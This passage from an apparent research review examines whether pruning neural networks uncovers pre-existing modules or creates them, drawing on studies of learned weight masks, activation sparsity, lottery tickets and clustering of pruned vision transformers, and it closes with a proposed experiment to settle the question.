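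Michaud and colleagues also pruned MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, a dense language model, to specialize it in Python code. After moderate retraining, the model performed as well with random neurons removed as with the neurons that had the smallest estimated effect on Python removed. They take this as a sign that the model has no clear division into Python and non-Python neurons, or at least none they could detect with their estimate.

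This seems to conflict with the specific neuron circuits of Li and Subramani, but the experiments differ. Python code requires a much wider range of skills than a single narrow task. Retraining also lets the remaining neurons compensate for the removed ones, which could hide a real difference between good and bad choices of neurons.

Pruning was useful even without clean modules. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning Llama and retraining it on Python gave better results than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. The researchers tested the pruned language models only on Python, so it is unknown how much of their other knowledge remained.

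### Sparse activations are a different constraint

Sparse weights limit which neurons are connected, while sparse activations limit how many neurons are active at once. Either can occur without the other. For example, a neuron with only four connections can be active on every token. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds a third term, circuit sparsity, which means that most features have no connection to most others. If each neuron or channel counts as a feature, sparse weights produce circuit sparsity automatically, but sparse activations do not.

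Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, took the second approach. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and let only the eight most active neurons in a layer respond to each token. They put no limit on the weights.

A language model described what activates each neuron, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. Its predictions were 87% accurate for the sparse model and 61% accurate for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model with equally wide layers reached only 67%, so width was not the main reason for the improvement.

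For 14 of 15 examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the model's chosen word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median size was 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits each have to work on many prompts for a task, so the two kinds are not directly comparable.

Weight sparsity and activation sparsity also interact. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights led to sparser activity in the residual stream without any extra constraint. Adding some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but adding too much made it worse. Since most of their models had both constraints, their results are not due to sparse weights alone.

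Activation can also be sparse across whole groups of neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. The designers fix the boundaries between experts in advance, much as Béna and Goodman did with their two modules, and training determines what each expert does. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the units inside such experts still respond to unrelated things. In their own model, training does not assign neurons to groups, and scores for single neurons cannot show whether particular neurons tend to be active together, as those in an expert are.

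## Whether pruning uncovers modules or creates them

Gao and colleagues limited the number of nonzero weights during training, so the circuits in their language models could form under that limit. A network pruned after ordinary training has already learned its task, and its modules may have formed before the pruning. If they did, researchers could prune a copy of the network to learn how the original works, but if pruning creates the modules, the copy may work differently from the original.

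### Three explanations

Pruning might uncover modules that the dense network already has. Weak connections between these modules would hide them from a clustering algorithm until pruning removed those connections. If so, pruning should reveal the modules without further training, and the modules in the pruned network should match those in the dense one.

Alternatively, retraining might reorganize the network into modules. Researchers usually keep training while they prune, and with fewer connections left, training could gather each sub-task into its own neurons. If so, pruning without retraining should produce little modularity, and the final groups of neurons should differ from those in the dense network.

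Some studies look for a module by learning which weights to keep for a given sub-task, and this search may itself create the module. There are so many possible subsets of weights that the search may find one that performs the sub-task even though the full network never used those weights as a unit. If so, the same search should work about as well in a network that has no modules.

### Learning a mask on frozen weights

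Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules in dense networks. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and learned a mask that keeps only the weights needed for one part of the task. They masked weights instead of neurons because two functions can share a neuron and still use different weights.

The program learns the mask by adjusting the chance of keeping each weight:

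1. Each weight gets a number l, and its chance of staying is 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). Every chance starts at 0.9, which corresponds to an l of about 2.2.
2. At each step, the program draws several random masks from these chances and measures the loss on the sub-task.
3. It changes the numbers to lower this loss plus a penalty, α Σ l. Like an L1 penalty, this pulls every number down with the same force, so a weight stays only if the sub-task needs it enough.
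4. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose chance is above one half.

Inverting the mask removes exactly the weights that the sub-task needed. If those weights form a separate module, the remaining network should fail at that sub-task but still perform the others.

In one task, the network had to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input indicating which operation to perform. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests that the network tends somewhat to use different weights for different functions. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if its mask had included every weight in the addition mask, the two would have shared only 26% of all the weights in either.

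When only the weights for one operation were left, the feedforward network tended to ignore the instruction and perform that operation every time. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers when instructed to perform the other operation, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

### The same function learned twice

In the double-addition task, the network receives four numbers and computes a + b and c + d, again modulo 100. Each pair has its own inputs and outputs. The feedforward network receives one pair at a time, because it cannot use the same weights for two sums at once. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs. Guessing would give 1%.

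| Network and pair tested | All weights | Only pair 1's weights | Without pair 1's weights | Only pair 2's weights | Without pair 2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, pair 1 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 1% | 92% |
| Feedforward, pair 2 | 100% | 1% | 94% | 100% | 21% |
| LSTM, pair 1 | 100% | 100% | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| LSTM, pair 2 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The feedforward network still gets 94% of the sums right on pair 2 without pair 1's weights. It fails on pair 1, as expected, because the removed weights include the ones that connect pair 1's inputs and outputs. The result for pair 2 is more informative because removing these weights would have ruined pair 2 as well if the hidden layers had used the same weights for both sums. The search for pair 1's weights also used no examples of pair 2, so it was not rewarded for leaving out weights that pair 2 needs.

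This is a double dissociation in an unpruned network. The simplest task given to Patil and colleagues' deep dense networks also had two halves, each with its own inputs and outputs. Those networks failed the path-weight test, but that test can miss a functional division. The masks make such a division more plausible in those networks but do not prove it, because the networks and tasks differ.

The separation is also wasteful, since both sums are the same function and one set of weights could compute them in turn. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks use different weights for different functions but do not reuse weights for the same function. Weight sharing between two computations depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the computations were. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because the weights that carry data to a shared module also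 transform the data, and networks do not easily learn to convert data from different sources into the same form.

They found the same pattern when a network learned a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Only the first layer has to change from one task to the next, yet the network shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. A shortage of weights may encourage sharing when the functions are the same. Béna and Goodman, however, found that a shortage of neurons encouraged specialization when the functions differed.

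Csordás and colleagues also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They learned a mask on images from nine of the ten classes, keeping the output weights of the missing class so that the network could still predict it. Accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, while the other classes lost little. When the mask was learned without airplanes, for example, the network mistook airplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

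They take this as evidence that each class depends on some weights of its own. But part of the effect may come from the search. With no airplanes in the data, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so the search can lower the loss by removing weights that lead to it, even if those weights also help somewhat with other classes.

### Sub-tasks within a larger task

The sums in the double-addition task are independent, but *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) applies learned masks to tasks whose parts the network must combine. In one task, the network sees four images, each showing two shapes, and must pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the fourth breaks this rule. A network could detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn the combination as a single pattern.

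Other versions used the number of shapes, and language versions used grammatical agreement, such as a singular subject with a singular verb. The researchers trained two types of convolutional network, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, and a small language model, BERT-Small. They then learned a mask for each sub-task on frozen weights, with a penalty on the number of weights kept, and ran two tests:

- The subnetwork on its own should do better on examples that depend on its sub-task than on examples that depend on the other.
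- The network without those weights should show the opposite pattern.

The tests covered 16 combinations of network, task and sub-task. The difference was statistically significant in all 16 for the subnetworks, but in only 8 for the networks that remained after ablating the subnetworks. The subnetwork test is easy to pass because the search rewards it directly. In the examples used to learn the "inside" mask, whether the shapes touch doesn't affect the right answer, so the search tends to remove weights that respond to it. The search does not directly reward leaving the other sub-task intact in the remaining network, so the ablation test is better evidence of modules.

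The results also varied within tasks. In ResNet-50 networks that had to combine number and touching, the ablation test worked for touching but not for number. Lepori and colleagues suggest that a small, modular subnetwork detects touching, while the computation of number is more spread out. The sizes of their masks do not fit this well, because the touching masks kept 4% to 42% of the weights they covered, while the number masks kept 1% to 9%.

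BERT-Small passed the ablation test more reliably when it started from pretrained weights than from random ones. Pretraining ResNet-50 on images from the tasks had no clear benefit. Earlier training can therefore affect how far a dense network separates its sub-tasks, without any change in sparsity.

### Masks that work in untrained networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, and Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, learned masks for networks with random weights. They found that an untrained network can perform far better than chance when selected weights are removed and the rest are left unchanged.

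A subnetwork that performs a function is weak evidence that the full network contained a module for it, because the search may have created the function by choosing which connections to keep. Suppose ten neurons carry the same signal to an output, through connections with random strengths between −1 and 1. There are 1,024 ways to choose which connections to keep. The total strength ranges from about −2.5 to 2.5, so the possible totals are on average about 0.005 apart, and the search can get close to almost any strength in that range. A network with millions of weights allows far more choices. Drori showed much the same in trained language models, where a search found circuits for a nonsense task that the model had never learned.

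To check whether the search itself creates the modules, Lepori and colleagues repeated their experiments on untrained networks. Masks again produced subnetworks that did better on their own sub-task than on the other. Subnetworks from trained and untrained networks did not differ significantly in any of the six ResNet-50 comparisons. On this test, then, the search alone could explain the ResNet-50 results.

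In the ablation test, however, an untrained ResNet-50 performed at chance on both sub-tasks after the researchers removed the subnetwork. Untrained BERT-Small networks often remained better at the sub-task whose subnetwork had been removed, the opposite of what would happen if that subnetwork were a module. Trained and untrained networks differed significantly on this test in seven of ten comparisons, so the search alone does not explain most of these results.

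The comparison still favours the trained networks, because the search settings were selected for modularity in those networks only. For each trained network and sub-task, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings and chose the one with the clearest separation after ablation, measured on separate validation data. They then used the same settings for the untrained networks.

An untrained network also has no learned solution that ablation could damage selectively. A stricter control would take a trained network known to mix its sub-tasks and check whether the search could make it look modular.

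Lepori and colleagues also compared the masks in one ResNet-50. They ran the search three times for each sub-task and measured the overlap in each layer, where 1 means identical. The three masks for "inside" overlapped by at least 0.96, and those for number by 0.13 to 0.52. Masks for different sub-tasks overlapped by 0.03 to 0.32.

Low overlap between the sub-task masks is not strong evidence of separation, because small sets overlap little by chance. These masks kept about 27% and 15% of the weights, and two random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 0.11. The overlap in the convolutional layers was between 0.03 and 0.12, so it may be no lower than chance.

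### What removal can do without retraining

Learned masks show that dense networks can contain separate functions, but they don't explain why magnitude pruning makes some networks more clusterable. Filan and colleagues found that before pruning, MLPs trained on images without a weight penalty were more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights, and that pruning increased the difference. They pruned more than 900 times over 20 epochs, with ten training steps between rounds, so their results cannot separate the effect of removing weights from the effect of retraining.

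Removing weights can by itself widen the gap between a network's n-cut and the average n-cut over all arrangements of its weights. In the earlier example with two inputs and two outputs, the straight connections have weight 0.9 and the crossed ones 0.1. The network's n-cut is 0.2 and the average is 0.77, so the gap is 0.57. Setting the two weak weights to zero lowers the network's n-cut to 0. In the arrangements where the two strong weights meet at one neuron, the n-cut rises to 1.33, if one ignores the neuron that has lost all its connections, as Filan and colleagues do. The average becomes 0.89, so the gap grows to 0.89 without retraining or any change in the groups.

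Zhang provides evidence of this in a real network, a vision transformer. The network was pruned in one step before any retraining, and the pattern of zeros then stayed fixed. Any clustering that comes from the positions of the zeros must therefore come from removing weights. The amount of this clustering is the difference between the results of the shuffle that keeps the zeros in place and the shuffle that does not.

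| Pruning | Increase in gap over the dense network | Part due to the positions of the zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 70% sparse | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Wanda, 90% sparse | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Magnitude, 70% sparse | 0.21 | 0.09 |

With Wanda, at least nearly three quarters of the increase comes from a pruning pattern that was complete before retraining began. The rest could come from retraining or from the sizes of the remaining weights. The type of retraining made little difference. At 70% sparsity, the gap was 0.55 when Zhang trained the pruned networks to imitate the dense network's outputs and 0.54 when they were trained on the correct labels. At 90%, it was 1.03 with both methods.

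This is the best evidence that removing connections causes most of the increase, at least with Wanda. But the pattern of zeros need not follow a division that the dense network already had. Wanda takes input activity into account, so inputs with low activity lose many of their connections, and some of the pattern may only reflect which inputs those are. With magnitude pruning, which ignores activity, the positions of the zeros account for less than half of the increase.

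Pruning can also raise modularity scores when a network has no learned modules to uncover. The chest X-ray networks in *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* were wired at random from the start, so the rise in Q after pruning cannot come from modules created by training. Global efficiency, which is high when short paths connect most pairs of points, fell in every case.

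After pruning, the networks that could not learn their random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. But they had learned nothing during retraining either, so the result is consistent both with pruning uncovering structure from earlier training and with retraining creating it.

### Whether functions become more separate

Even if removal explains the clusters in the weights, the network's functions may stay as mixed as before. Zhang tested this by looking for class circuits in the same vision transformers. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that reproduces the network's own decisions about one class, such as whether an image shows an alligator. The method follows Gao and colleagues but limits the rescaling that Drori identified as a source of misleading circuits. Zhang also trimmed the circuits so that circuits from different networks matched their respective networks'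 decisions equally well.

The table gives averages for 100 ImageNet classes. The shared core consists of the nodes in at least 90% of the class circuits.

| Network | Modularity gap | Circuit size (share of all nodes) | Shared core relative to circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| 70% sparse, retrained | 0.54 | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| 90% sparse, retrained | 1.03 | 15.8% | 19.7% |

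The gap nearly quadrupled, but the circuits became slightly larger and shared at least as much with each other as before. They contained far fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The clusters in the weights therefore do not correspond to a cleaner separation between classes. The clusters could still separate features that many classes use, but class circuits would not show this.

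Class circuits reflect real structure in the dense network. Zhang pruned the network to 70% in one step without retraining, then restored some of the removed weights. Restoring weights in a class's own dense circuit undid 93% of the damage to the classes after Wanda pruning and 81% after magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. For example, accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored weights in the alligator circuit.

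The dense network thus already has some functional organization, and circuits found in it before pruning predict where pruning does harm. But these circuits are large and overlap, so they are not modules in the usual sense.

Lepori and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. They pruned the three ResNet-50 networks trained on number and touching, then repeated their mask tests. The results closely resembled those for the dense networks, so pruning had made the sub-tasks neither more nor less separate.

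Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organize computation around sparsity, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organized. That would explain why Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits and Zhang did not. Zhang also retrained the networks for only two epochs at a low learning rate, and longer retraining might have reorganized them more. Training the same transformer with sparse weights from the start would test Zhang's suggestion.

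### Lottery tickets

Lottery ticket research addresses a related question about performance. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2019) trained a network, pruned it, and reset the remaining weights to their original random values. The sparse network could then train about as well as the dense one. *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Recurrent Computation* (2025) describes this as evidence that good pruning can uncover effective subnetworks that exist before training.

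In larger networks, resetting the weights to their initial values often fails. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues found in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) that resetting them to their values from early in training works better. By that point, different runs from the same weights lead to closely related solutions. The subnetwork in these networks therefore seems to depend on the first part of training as well as on the random initial weights.

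Frankle and Bau's work suggests that retraining need not reorganize a network completely. They reset the surviving weights to their early values after every round of pruning, and a little over half of the concept detectors in ResNet-50 kept their concept even at 89% sparsity. The other detectors changed or disappeared. The early weights and the surviving connections were apparently enough to lead many neurons to the same role.

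None of these results shows that the subnetwork is modular. A subnetwork can train well even if its remaining connections are spread evenly over the whole network. To link these results to modularity, one would have to cluster the surviving connections after each reset and check whether the same groups reappear.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate uncovering from reorganization, one could start with a single dense network and make several copies. One copy would lose its smallest weights in a single step, without retraining. A second would lose the same weights and then train further with the zeros fixed. A third would lose the same number of weights at random before retraining, and a fourth would stay dense but train for equally long. The explanations predict different results:

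| Measurement | If pruning uncovers the division | If retraining creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after removing the smallest weights | Widens | Hardly changes |
| Groups after retraining | Stay much the same | Change, and the gap widens |
| Gap after random pruning and retraining | Does not widen | May widen too |
| Final groups applied to the dense weights | Low n-cut | n-cut near that of random groups |

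The last measurement avoids a problem with comparing groups directly. Dense networks are only weakly clusterable, so many divisions may have almost the same n-cut, and the algorithm may return a different one each time. Two sets of groups could then differ even if pruning had changed nothing important.

Applying the pruned network's groups to the dense weights shows whether those groups were already a good division before pruning. In the dense MNIST networks, the best divisions that Filan and colleagues found had an average n-cut of about 10.0, while a random division into 12 equal groups would score about 11. If the pruned network's groups scored near 10.0 on the dense weights, that would support the view that pruning uncovers modules, while a score near 11 would support the view that pruning reorganizes the network. This range is narrow, so the experiment would need many networks. It could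 also include some networks that started with clustered weights to check the method, which should recover their known original groups.

Clusters can become clearer while functions stay mixed, so each copy would also need an ablation test. These tests would work best with moderate pruning, because pruning to high sparsity in one step can badly damage accuracy and make ablation hard to interpret. If the researchers use learned masks, they would need to choose the search settings separately for trained and untrained networks.

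Zhang's study comes closest to this design, but Zhang measured the pruned networks' modularity after retraining. For the restoration test, Zhang also pruned networks in one step without retraining them. Clustering those networks and applying the resulting groups to the dense weights would supply much of the missing comparison without new training.
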